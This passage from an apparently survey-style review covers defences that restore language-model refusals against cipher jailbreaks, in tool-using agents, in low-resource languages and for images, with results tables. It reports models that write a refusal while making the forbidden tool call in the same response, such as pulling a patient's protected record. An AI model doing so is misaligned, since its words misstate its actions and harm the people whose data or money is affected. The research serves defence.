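TERM, the method that Dang and colleagues propose, intervenes while the model writes and borrows nothing from plain text. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens and compares this with the level at the end of the prompt. If attention stays more diffuse, TERM weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the hidden state:

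h_out = h_in + ωR

Here R is the layer's normal update and ω lies between −1 and 1. The method stopped 97% to 100% of Cipher attacks on the three main models, and the models refused fewer plain harmless prompts than they did without a defence.

This success is only weak evidence that meaning appears late, because TERM stopped readable attacks about as often on Llama and Qwen. AdaSteer, which sets its strength from the prompt, stopped 75% to 88% of Cipher attacks on the same models. Some sign of harm may therefore be present before the model starts writing, or AdaSteer may be reacting to the unusual format. Testing harmless requests in the same ciphers would help distinguish these explanations, but the over-refusal tests used only ordinary text.

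No published study seems to have carried hidden states from plain requests to encoded versions of the same requests and checked whether the model then refused the harmful ones and answered the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they only read a direction and didn't change the model's states. The experiment should be easier than for pictures or languages, because software can recover the exact plain request from Base64. But, as with a translation, a deployed system could check the decoded text instead. Borrowing hidden states would be more useful for ciphers that the model can read but the software doesn't recognise, though the direction or offset would then have to come from other inputs.

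## Tool-using agents: restoring the refusal signal from chat

Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it a prompt that describes tools, such as functions that look up a patient's record or send a payment. The model can then answer in text, write a structured call with a tool's name and arguments, or do both in one response. Ordinary software finds the call and runs it. Safety training mostly teaches models to write refusals, but a written refusal doesn't stop the software from running a call in the same response.

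In an example from *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Gemma 3 27B to "quietly pull" a patient's full record without submitting an access request. The model wrote that it could not do so and cited privacy rules, but in the same response it called the record tool with the option for protected health information switched on.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading commercial and open models in February 2026. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Across the six models, 219 such cases remained even when the system prompt stressed safety. The test scored only the text after the last call, so some of these models may have made the call before deciding to refuse. Claude's rate was lower partly because it rarely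 used tools. Under a neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of runs.

### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 384 harmful and 384 harmless requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions, for 2,304 prompts in total: plain chat, chat with tools available, and chat with tools and added pressure to comply. The wording differs somewhat between versions because the tool prompts name specific tools and the chat prompts mention none.

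Each of the 20 tools has a fixed rule for whether a call is unsafe. A rule might flag a call that requests protected data or leaves a required approval field empty. Using fixed rules avoids the errors of a language-model judge, although the rules flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. The table shows results without added pressure, in per cent.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat |
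|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

A model's refusal in chat is a poor guide to what it does with tools. These rates imply that Qwen made unsafe calls for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and 62% of those it had answered. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, which makes it look safest, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

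### Copying the refusal score from the chat run

To test whether a weakened refusal signal causes the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues used the one-component form of activation patching:

1. Compute a difference-in-means direction r̂ from harmful and harmless chat prompts, at the last token before the response.
2. Run the chat version of a harmful request and record its score along the direction, h_chat · r̂.
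3. Run the tool version and give its hidden state the chat score at the same layer: h′ = h_tool + ((h_chat − h_tool) · r̂) r̂.
4. Let the model respond, and apply the rules for forbidden calls.

If a request scores 8 in chat and 3 with tools, the patch adds 5r̂ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. This is the most direct form of borrowing, because the chat run supplies the exact score for each request.

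Average scores for the refusal signal fell clearly from chat to tool runs in every model except Llama. Lower scores predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. The next table shows the effect of restoring the score. Its last three columns are percentages of the calls that were unsafe before the patch.

| Model | Unsafe calls before patching (% of requests) | No longer unsafe | Model made a safe call | Model made no call |
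|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Command R 7B | 12 | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 90 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61 | 13 | 3 | 9 |

Patching prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four models, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but that figure is based on only about 40 unsafe calls. Llama's small gain makes sense because its average score had barely dropped, leaving little to restore. Llama's results also need caution because its rate of unsafe calls without any edit was 61% in this test and 29% in the main one.

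When the model made no call, it might have refused, asked for a missing detail, or given harmful advice in text. The test doesn't distinguish these outcomes. It also included no harmless requests, so we don't know how many legitimate calls the patch would have stopped.

As with translations, a system that has the chat version of a request could skip patching and block the tools whenever the model refuses that version. By calculation from the first table, this rule would have stopped between 35% (Mistral) and 72% (Qwen) of unsafe calls, more than patching did for every model except Gemma. It would have blocked few legitimate requests in this benchmark, because the models refused at most 1% of harmless chat prompts. In practice, however, each tool request would first have to be rewritten as a chat request.

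### Doubts about the direction

The weak results could mean that restoring refusal isn't enough, or that the direction doesn't capture refusal well. The table shows the percentage of chat prompts the models refused before and after the two usual tests: removing the direction, which should lower refusals, and adding it, which should raise them. It also gives the KL divergence, which measures how much removing the direction changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests (zero means no change).

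| Model | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78 → 94 | 0 → 33 | 1.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 → 33 | 0 → 0 | 0.25 |
| Command R 7B | 68 → 33 | 0 → 41 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 → 100 | 0 → 1 | 11.34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71 → 59 | 1 → 24 | 0.28 |

(Half of Command R's outputs with the direction added were garbled. Gemma's figure for removal comes from a corrected version of the direction, because removing the original one garbled its output.)

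Qwen refused more often whether the researchers added the direction or removed it. When they removed it in the tool runs, Qwen's unsafe calls fell from 46% to 23.5% of requests, a larger relative drop than from restoring the chat score. Qwen's score along this direction therefore can't simply measure how ready it is to refuse. Gemma failed both tests, so its 90% result probably comes from a general suppression of tool calls.

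Gupta and colleagues' method of choosing the layer may be responsible. Arditi and colleagues accepted a direction only if removing it gave a KL divergence below 0.1, and they excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may correspond to particular opening words such as "I cannot" rather than to refusal in general. Gupta and colleagues instead took the layer with the largest difference between harmful and harmless prompts. This rule favours late layers because hidden states tend to grow as layers add to them, and the selected layers were at 81% to 84% of the depth in all five models. Only Command R's direction met the KL limit.

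Other layers met the limit in Qwen (4 of 21 candidates) and Llama (11 of 41), but none did in Mistral or Gemma. Repeating the patching test at those Qwen and Llama layers would show whether a better direction restores more refusals. Command R is the fairest test so far, because removing its direction halved refusals with little effect on harmless prompts. Patching prevented 34% of its unsafe calls, again mostly by suppressing the call. There were only about 36 unsafe calls, so the confidence interval is wide, from 20% to 49%.

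### The decision to call a tool and the threshold for refusing

Models seem to have a separate internal signal for whether to use a tool at all. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss". Qwen3-8B called a tool for one and answered the other in text. They averaged the difference between the paired prompts' hidden states at layer 24. Adding this average difference made the model start a tool call for every test prompt it would otherwise have answered in text, and subtracting it prevented calls. They also found that the prompt's instructions on how to format a tool call strongly bias the model towards making one by default.

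Restoring the refusal score may work partly by weakening this default, without making the model better at telling safe calls from unsafe ones. That would explain why so many patched models made no call. Measuring the angle between the refusal direction and the tool-call vector in the same model would be a simple first check.

Tools also seem to raise the level of perceived harm at which a model refuses. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower when the models had tools and instructions to use them than in chat. Much of the drop appeared even when the prompt only listed the tools and told the model to reply in ordinary English.

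A harmfulness direction computed from chat separated harmful from harmless tool requests fairly well, with an AUC of 0.758 to 0.913. But at the same harm score, models refused less often with tools than in chat, especially when the score was low. A similar gap appears in some low-resource languages, where a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it.

Suppose a model refuses requests with a refusal score above 2 in chat and above 5 with tools. A harmful request scores 4 in chat, so the model refuses it, but 3 with tools, so the model carries it out. Restoring the score to 4 would still leave it below 5, and the model would still carry out the request. If real models work this way, a repair has to raise the score above its chat value.

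Steering can reduce unsafe tool calls, but the stronger steering that Gupta and colleagues tried also stopped legitimate calls. On Mistral, mild steering lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests and left tool use on harmless requests unchanged. Steering about twice as strong lowered unsafe calls to 1%, but tool use on harmless requests fell from 51% to 5%.

A direction fitted to tool calls may be more precise. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) derives one by weighting hidden states by how often each request led to an unsafe call. Subtracting this direction in Llama-3.1-8B reduced unsafe runs in simulated environments from 59.5% to 41.5%. Across all the models and edits tested, accuracy on ordinary tool tasks changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points. Unlike borrowing a direction from chat, this method needs examples of unsafe tool calls. The researchers could not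 set a strength for reducing unsafe calls in their two Qwen models, because neither made any relevant calls in the tuning data. The measured reduction also depends on the judge, ranging from 12 to 39 points across three judges for Llama-3.1-70B.

### The format of the tool descriptions

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to how prompts describe tools, usually in JSON, a data format with nested brackets and labelled fields. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent.

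They computed a direction from harmful and harmless chat requests, then added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time. The table shows the AUC for separating harmful from harmless requests with this direction.

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Agent's role added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
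| Tool descriptions added in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Tool descriptions in plain text instead | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The JSON descriptions caused the largest drop in every model, and rewriting them as plain text reversed most of it. Replacing the meaningful words with invented ones while keeping the JSON hardly helped, so the format matters more than the content. Part of the signal is also still present in a different direction. On Llama, a direction computed from agent inputs reached 0.834 on those inputs, compared with 0.740 for the chat direction.

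The results look closer to those of Rodríguez and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. On the same Llama model, Rodríguez and colleagues found an AUC of 0.809 when they applied their chat direction to tool requests. In both tests, the signal was weaker with tools but well above chance. A weaker signal and a higher threshold could both contribute to the lost refusals.

Pan and colleagues also tried to undo the format's effect inside the model. They averaged, over harmful requests, the difference between Llama's hidden states with JSON and with plain text, then subtracted that average while Llama responded. This resembles CMRM, which subtracts the shift caused by a blank picture. At a moderate strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable.

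This test included only harmful requests. JSON moved the states of harmful requests away from refusal at every layer, but it moved the states of harmless requests towards refusal in the later layers. Subtracting the shift for harmful requests from the states of every request could therefore cause needless refusals.

SafeKeep, the proposed repair, first has the same model read the request with plain-text tool descriptions and judge whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If the model judges the request safe, the ordinary agent handles it with the JSON descriptions. Otherwise, the system blocks the tools and starts the model's response with a refusal. This is much like checking a chat version of the request, but the system can produce the plain-text version automatically. SafeKeep does not change the model's hidden states.

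Across four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm's harmful tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same check with JSON descriptions reached 45.0%, so the change of format accounts for much of the gain. Correct handling of harmless tasks fell from about 98% to 89%, calculated by removing the harmful tasks from the overall accuracy. This is a real loss, though acceptable for many uses. Pan and colleagues conclude that SafeKeep preserves the agents' ability to handle tasks, but the overall accuracy they report, which rose from 60.9% to 79.6%, averages equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks.

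### Restating the original request

In agents that work with pictures, the original request may lose influence as tool outputs accumulate. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 vision-language models tools for zooming, labelling pictures, reading text and running code. With the tools, the average share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose from 32.3% to 38.0% across three benchmarks. The share rose for every model, including Claude Opus 4.7 (20.8% to 25.5%) and GPT-5.4 (14.6% to 16.8%). These increases are modest compared with the gaps above, but the test scored final answers rather than forbidden tool calls.

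Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose. This is weak evidence that the calls cause the failures, because a model that is going to refuse would probably make fewer calls anyway. A more direct experiment repeated the original request and picture just before the final answer. Failures fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. If this is a relative reduction, it recovers about half of the 5.7 points. The content of the tool outputs seems to matter less, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to about the same failure rate as a real one, 34%.

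Restating the request and patching both bring back information from the original request just before the model responds. Restating does this through the ordinary input, so the model can process the whole request again instead of receiving one number at one layer. It also works on commercial models whose hidden states are inaccessible. Takehi and colleagues did not measure whether restating the request also makes models refuse harmless requests.

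A written safety reminder also helped in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. On requests that the models refused in chat, a system prompt with safety instructions lowered the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% on Gemma and from 37% to 11% on Llama, compared with a neutral prompt. The rate fell only from 63% to 39% on Qwen and from 25% to 23% on Mistral. The relative reductions on Llama and Qwen were larger than those from patching, although the two tests used different sets of requests.

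## Training or editing the weights instead

The repairs described so far change hidden states on every request. If a fixed change can bring badly covered inputs into line with English text, a developer could make that change once, in the model's weights. The repaired model can then run on ordinary software, usually at its original speed, and everyone who downloads the weights gets the repair. Training can also teach earlier layers to separate harmful and harmless inputs whose hidden states have merged, which no added vector can do.

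For some operations, steering and editing are equivalent, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain. Part of a layer adds Wz to the hidden state, where W is a weight matrix and z holds the layer's internal values. Strengthening that output along a unit direction r̂ gives

Wz + a r̂(r̂ᵀWz) = (W + a r̂r̂ᵀW)z

so the developer can compute the new matrix in advance. However, this is the same kind of amplification that D'Incà and colleagues first tried on images, where it made models refuse many safe pictures. Their remedy, re-centring, subtracts a constant, which a weight matrix can't do (a separate bias term could). A gate isn't linear, so it can't become part of the matrix either. The more selective forms of steering therefore need a different kind of edit.

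### Sparse weight editing for low-resource languages

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, fit such an edit for languages. They first look for "safety neurons", units in the MLP step that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. A neuron qualifies if this difference is more than two standard deviations above its layer's average, or larger than one standard deviation of the neuron's own activity.

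In a preliminary test, Liang and colleagues multiplied the activations of the English safety neurons by a factor above 1 while the model ran, without changing the weights. This made harmful responses less common in several languages, but by substantially different amounts. Low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English, and the researchers conclude that amplification in those languages strengthens an activation pattern that points in the wrong direction. They don't report how amplification affected responses to harmless requests.

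Their edit tries to correct the pattern itself. For one layer, let the rows of X_low be the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in low-resource languages, and the rows of X_safe its inputs for harmless prompts. W contains the weights of the safety neurons, and Y their activations on harmful English prompts. The gap to close is D = Y − X_low W. The edit ΔW minimises

‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖², subject to rank(ΔW) ≤ r

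The first term moves harmful prompts towards the English pattern, the second discourages changes to harmless ones, and the third keeps the edit small. The rank limit confines the edit to a few independent patterns, which reduces the risk of fitting noise in a small sample. Because the objective ignores the nonlinear step inside each neuron, it has an exact solution that needs no gradient training:

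1. Compute Q = X_lowᵀX_low + γX_safeᵀX_safe + λI and factor it as Q = RᵀR.
2. Compute M = Q⁻¹X_lowᵀD, the best edit without the rank limit.
3. Keep the r largest singular components of RM, and multiply the result by R⁻¹.

The second term only penalizes changes to harmless prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that they stay unchanged. Suppose a harmful and a harmless prompt give the layer the same input x, with a gap of d to the English pattern. Ignoring the other prompts, λ and the rank limit, the best compromise is xΔW = d/(1 + γ), and this change applies to both prompts. Like an added vector, the edit can't separate prompts whose states have already merged at the layer it changes.

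Liang and colleagues tested 313 harmful prompts in each of eight languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. They compared the edit with the training method from *MPO* (2025), which teaches a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones in other languages by the same margin as in English. The table shows the percentage of responses that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, calculated from the published counts.

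| Model | No repair, 8 languages | Edit | MPO | Both | Bengali: no repair → edit | Hebrew: no repair → edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 57 → 46 | 35 → 37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 35 → 21 | 12 → 15 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 66 → 55 | 48 → 43 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 60 → 48 | 27 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 58 → 49 | 38 → 26 |
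| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 50 → 36 | 32 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 31 → 19 | 15 → 8 |

The edit made every model safer on average, but Bengali responses remained far less safe than those in most other languages, and Hebrew responses got slightly worse on both Llama models. MPO alone did better than the edit on all five Qwen models. Combining the two gave the lowest average on every model, which suggests that they complement each other.

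Part of the gain is a general rise in caution. On Qwen2.5-3B, unsafe English responses also fell, from 19% to 4%. On Qwen2-0.5B, English was the least safe language before the edit, with 72% of responses unsafe, so there was little safe behaviour to copy. Liang and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless prompts. In their tests of general ability, most multilingual maths and knowledge scores changed by less than a point. The exceptions were drops of 2.5 points in maths and 1.7 in knowledge for Qwen2-0.5B, 2.4 in maths for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 2.3 in knowledge for Qwen2.5-3B.

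Neither the rank nor the method of choosing neurons mattered much. On Llama-3.2-1B, a rank of 4 worked about as well as 512, and neurons chosen by another group's method gave a slightly lower unsafe rate. Removing the examples meant to protect ordinary ability had a larger effect, lowering the maths score from 18.4% to 11.0% with almost no change in safety.

### Other repairs for languages

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and sorts the methods by whether they adapt the training data, the training objective or the model's internal parameters. MPO belongs to the second group. The third includes sparse weight editing and a method that copies safety-critical layers from a model with good safety training into one specialised in a low-resource language.

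*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), another method in the third group, edits the weights of selected attention heads without using English hidden states. It first finds the heads that matter most for simple tasks in each language, such as naming a country's capital, by patching each head's normal activation into runs with scrambled examples and measuring how far the right answer recovers. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers, subtracts the original weights to get a "harm vector", and subtracts a multiple of that vector from the output weights of the chosen heads. This changes about 3% of the model's parameters.

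A version with one set of heads for all languages worked less well in low-resource languages on three of the four models tested. On Phi-3.5, the average attack success rate on MultiJail, a set of translated harmful requests, fell from 20% to 4% in five high-resource languages, but only from 22% to 19% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. On the researchers' own benchmark, the same model became less safe in Bengali and Telugu. General test scores barely changed, but the researchers didn't test for over-refusal.

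Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that all these methods bring only marginal gains when pretraining barely covered a language. That limit applies to steering too, since steering relies on distinctions the model has already learned. Both approaches also need a source language in which the model is already safe. When *MPO* used Arabic, Bengali or Swahili as the reference instead of English, multilingual safety did not effectively improve. Similarly, refusal directions from Bashkir transferred poorly to English.

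### Matching pictures to text during training

For pictures, developers can train the connection between the image encoder and the language model so that a picture's hidden states match its caption's. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, started with 20,531 harmful pictures and a caption for each. LLaVA-1.6 refused to describe 52% of the gun scenes when given captions, but only 2% when given pictures. The researchers located the layers where words like "sorry" first gain the most probability, and found that pictures and their captions had quite different hidden states there. Adding the caption's average state to the picture's states during inference increased refusals, most of all at those layers.

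Their text-guided alignment (TGA) trains the model to produce this match itself. For each training picture, another model writes a caption, and a search retrieves a related text from a collection of about 1.16 million. The model being trained receives the retrieved text, the picture and an instruction. Let I_j, C_j and R_j be the average hidden states of the picture, the caption and the retrieved text at layer j. TGA adds this term to the usual training loss:

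Σ_j [ −cos(I_j, C_j) + log(1 + exp(cos(R_j, C_j) − cos(I_j, C_j))) ]

The first part pulls the picture towards its caption. The second part grows when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the picture is, which discourages the model from copying the retrieved text.

The TGA model refused 21% of harmful pictures, averaged over seven categories, compared with about 1% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. That language model alone refused 34% of the captions, so TGA transferred a little under two-thirds of a fairly weak safety behaviour. On most general benchmarks, TGA matched or beat a version of LLaVA-1.5 built on the same language model. As with MARS, refusals to describe a picture are fairly weak evidence of safety, and the safety test included no harmless pictures.

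TGA needs no safety training on pictures, but the collection it retrieves texts from includes 5,000 harmful texts generated for the purpose. A retrieved text could therefore directly indicate to the model that a picture is harmful. This probably isn't the main explanation for TGA's safety, because giving retrieved texts to LLaVA-1.5 at inference did not significantly improve that model's safety.

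#### ReGap

ReGap acts earlier, while the image encoder and the language model are frozen and only the small network between them learns. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) found in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* that models with a larger distance between image and text representations gave more unsafe responses. The correlation was 0.78 for the distance after pretraining and 0.71 after fine-tuning, but both figures come from only a handful of models.

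ReGap adds a penalty on the average squared distance between every picture token v_a and every text token t_b of the same training example, measured where they enter the language model:

L = (1/mn) Σ_a Σ_b ‖v_a − t_b‖²

Here m and n are the numbers of picture and text tokens. Expanding the square shows what the penalty contains:

L = ‖v̄ − t̄‖² + S_v + S_t

where v̄ and t̄ are the two averages, and S_v and S_t measure how widely each group spreads around its own average. The first term is the modality shift, which CMRM tries to cancel with an added vector. The second also pushes picture tokens towards one another, which could erase visual detail. The measured loss was small, though. Scores on ten general benchmarks averaged 47.1 without ReGap and 46.5 with it, calculated from the individual results. The score for reading text in pictures fell from 58.2 to 55.6.

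Yang and colleagues also combined ReGap with defences that act on a finished model. SimCLIP and RobustCLIP replace the image encoder with one trained to resist manipulated pictures. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over seven tests.

| Other defence | Without ReGap | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| CMRM | 45.2 | 40.5 |
| SimCLIP | 44.2 | 33.5 |
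| RobustCLIP | 43.9 | 33.6 |

ReGap and CMRM work about equally well alone, and using both gives nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they don't seem to make the same correction. Neither helped on FigStep, where the unsafe rate was 59.0% without a defence, 58.8% with ReGap and 62.8% with CMRM. The best combination had an average unsafe rate of 33.5%, far above the language model's 12.4% on text alone, although Yang and colleagues write that the combinations make the model as safe as a text-only one. ReGap helped other models more, lowering the average from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4, which Yang and colleagues could test on only three of the seven sets.

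### Inference-time and training-time repair compared

Few studies test both approaches under the same conditions. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that research on steering mostly compares steering methods with one another or with prompting. For pictures, there are the ReGap comparison and the earlier one in which VLGuard fine-tuning made LLaVA-1.5-7B safer than CMRM did. For languages, Aziz and colleagues compared their gate only with other inference-time methods, and Liang and colleagues compared their edit only with training. Both groups used Qwen2.5-7B, but one counted refusals and the other unsafe responses, so their results can't show which works better. It is also unclear how either approach compares with training for tool-using agents.

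The closest controlled comparison, *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), uses text jailbreaks. The method uses a steering vector to find the attention heads and neurons that contribute to refusal, then strengthens or weakens each one in the weights. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised refusals of two kinds of jailbreak from 49.9% to 88.2%, while ordinary steering reached 60.5% at about the same rate of over-refusal. The edit also lowered average accuracy on three ability tests from 35.5% to 28.0%. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same small dataset often made the model refuse harmless requests, but that dataset contained only examples of the desired behaviour. Training that mixes in ordinary requests, as the better VLGuard versions do, would be a fairer comparison.

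Steering usually needs a few hundred prompts, and Aziz and colleagues' gate needs only a few dozen in the target language. Training on preferences takes far more. In one Hindi study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. But TGA and ReGap need no unsafe pictures, so steering isn't always the better choice when safety data is scarce.

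Steering is easier to undo than a weight change, since an operator can switch it off or change its strength for a single request. A developer can also subtract a stored weight edit, but can't easily remove one effect of full training while keeping the others.

Later training can undo an edit's effect without reversing the edit itself. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on data with about 0.1% refusals raised the rate to 61% but reversed less than 1% of the weight change. A separate run of reinforcement learning left the rate at 7%. Glass and colleagues did not test an edit that adds refusals, but a safety edit could fade similarly if later training rewards compliance. Developers should therefore retest safety edits, like steering vectors, after any further training.

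Most weight changes add nothing to response time. TGA is an exception among the training methods because its full version also retrieves a text for each picture at inference. Steering with a fixed vector or a simple gate adds little time, but ShiftDC's extra runs nearly doubled response time.

Neither approach reliably covers inputs that the developer didn't anticipate. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English alone doesn't ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, and that safety training transfers better between related languages such as Polish and Czech. Liang and colleagues tested their edit on new prompts, but fitted it with data from the same eight languages, so their results don't show whether it works in other languages. ReGap offers somewhat better evidence of generalisation, because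 it was trained without harmful requests and still reduced unsafe responses on most of the tests.

Steering and small weight edits both require access to the model's internals, so access rarely decides between them. It matters more when choosing between steering and training. ReGap has to be applied during pretraining, and when Yang and colleagues applied the same penalty during fine-tuning, the model could stop producing useful output. Someone who downloads a finished vision-language model can therefore use CMRM but would have to repeat much of the training to use ReGap. For a developer who is about to train a new version anyway, steering is most useful as a temporary repair for the current version, or to supplement training that doesn't fully close the gap.

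## Costs: lost capability, needless refusals and other side effects

Steering can also change responses that needed no repair. The model may refuse harmless requests, write worse text or lose skills unrelated to safety. Much of the evidence on these side effects comes from steering English text for purposes other than safety, so it applies only partly to borrowing internal states from other inputs.

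### How an added vector does harm

A steering vector rarely changes only one feature. Language models appear to represent more features than their hidden states have dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles. Moving a state along one direction therefore also moves it along others.

In the two-coordinate example from the background section, the refusal direction is r̂ = (1, 0), and the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 2. Suppose a developer adds v = (−3, 4) to make the model's tone friendlier. The overlap with refusal is v · r̂ = −3. Since v has length 5, the cosine similarity is −0.6. A harmful English request moves from (4, 0) to (1, 4), and the model now answers it. Subtracting the overlap gives

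v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂ = (0, 4)

This vector moves the request to (4, 4), so the model still refuses and the tone changes as much as before.

Overlap affects borrowed refusal vectors in the same way. Adding the vector (4, 3) would restore refusals but also increase the second coordinate by 3, which might control the reply's tone or language.

Strong steering can also move a hidden state outside the range that later layers processed during training, which may make the output incoherent. Braun lists this and overlap between features as likely reasons why steering degrades performance, and expects both risks to grow with steering strength. Without a gate, the steering vector acts on harmless requests as strongly as on harmful ones.

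### Why the effect varies between prompts

Braun's experiments used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Let m be Llama-2-7B-Chat's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. The effect of steering on a prompt is

Δm = m_steered − m

For many behaviours, Δm is positive on average but negative for some prompts, which means the vector pushes the model towards the wrong answer on those prompts.

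This can happen because the steering vector is an average. Suppose two prompts need a shift of +4 along one direction and a third needs −2. The average shift is +2, which is too weak for the first two and wrong for the third. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired hidden states pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of states were well separated along the vector. The required strength may also vary, so a fixed shift could leave some prompts unchanged and distort others.

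A developer can easily make both of Braun's measurements before any steering. If the steering direction is borrowed from other inputs, though, the developer would have to make them on the target inputs, because English prompts can yield very similar directions that fit Yoruba prompts or pictures badly.

### A broad test of side effects

The most detailed comparison of steering methods is SteerScope, an evaluation suite from October 2026. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen of the methods change hidden states, two are forms of prompting, and two are forms of fine-tuning.

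Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers generated 72 pairs of responses, with the concept in only one response of each pair. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clear).

Eleven further measures covered side effects:

- **Writing and instructions:** fluency, relevance to the instruction, and IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys exact instructions.
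- **Ability:** SuperGLUE for language understanding, MMLU for knowledge, and the easiest problems from MATH.
- **Safety and reliability:** TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, and the rates of successful attacks and needless refusals on JailbreakBench.

For each measure j with range s_j, where higher is better, the loss is

d_j = (score without steering − score with steering) / s_j

The sign is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. The overall side effect is the plain average of the eleven losses, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten points on a 100-point scale.

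Some methods that change hidden states made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but every method that did so also had larger side effects. The prompt was a short instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. A-PSR, which learns a vector for every layer and sets its strength separately for each token, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with overall side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that compute a vector directly from hidden states, such as difference-in-means, generally had a worse trade-off between concept strength and side effects than methods that learn one by gradient descent.

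The average weights all measures equally, but the result holds under most other weightings. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the share was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The choice of layer is a more serious limitation, because some methods might have done better at a layer chosen for them. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one.

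#### How much of this applies to borrowing

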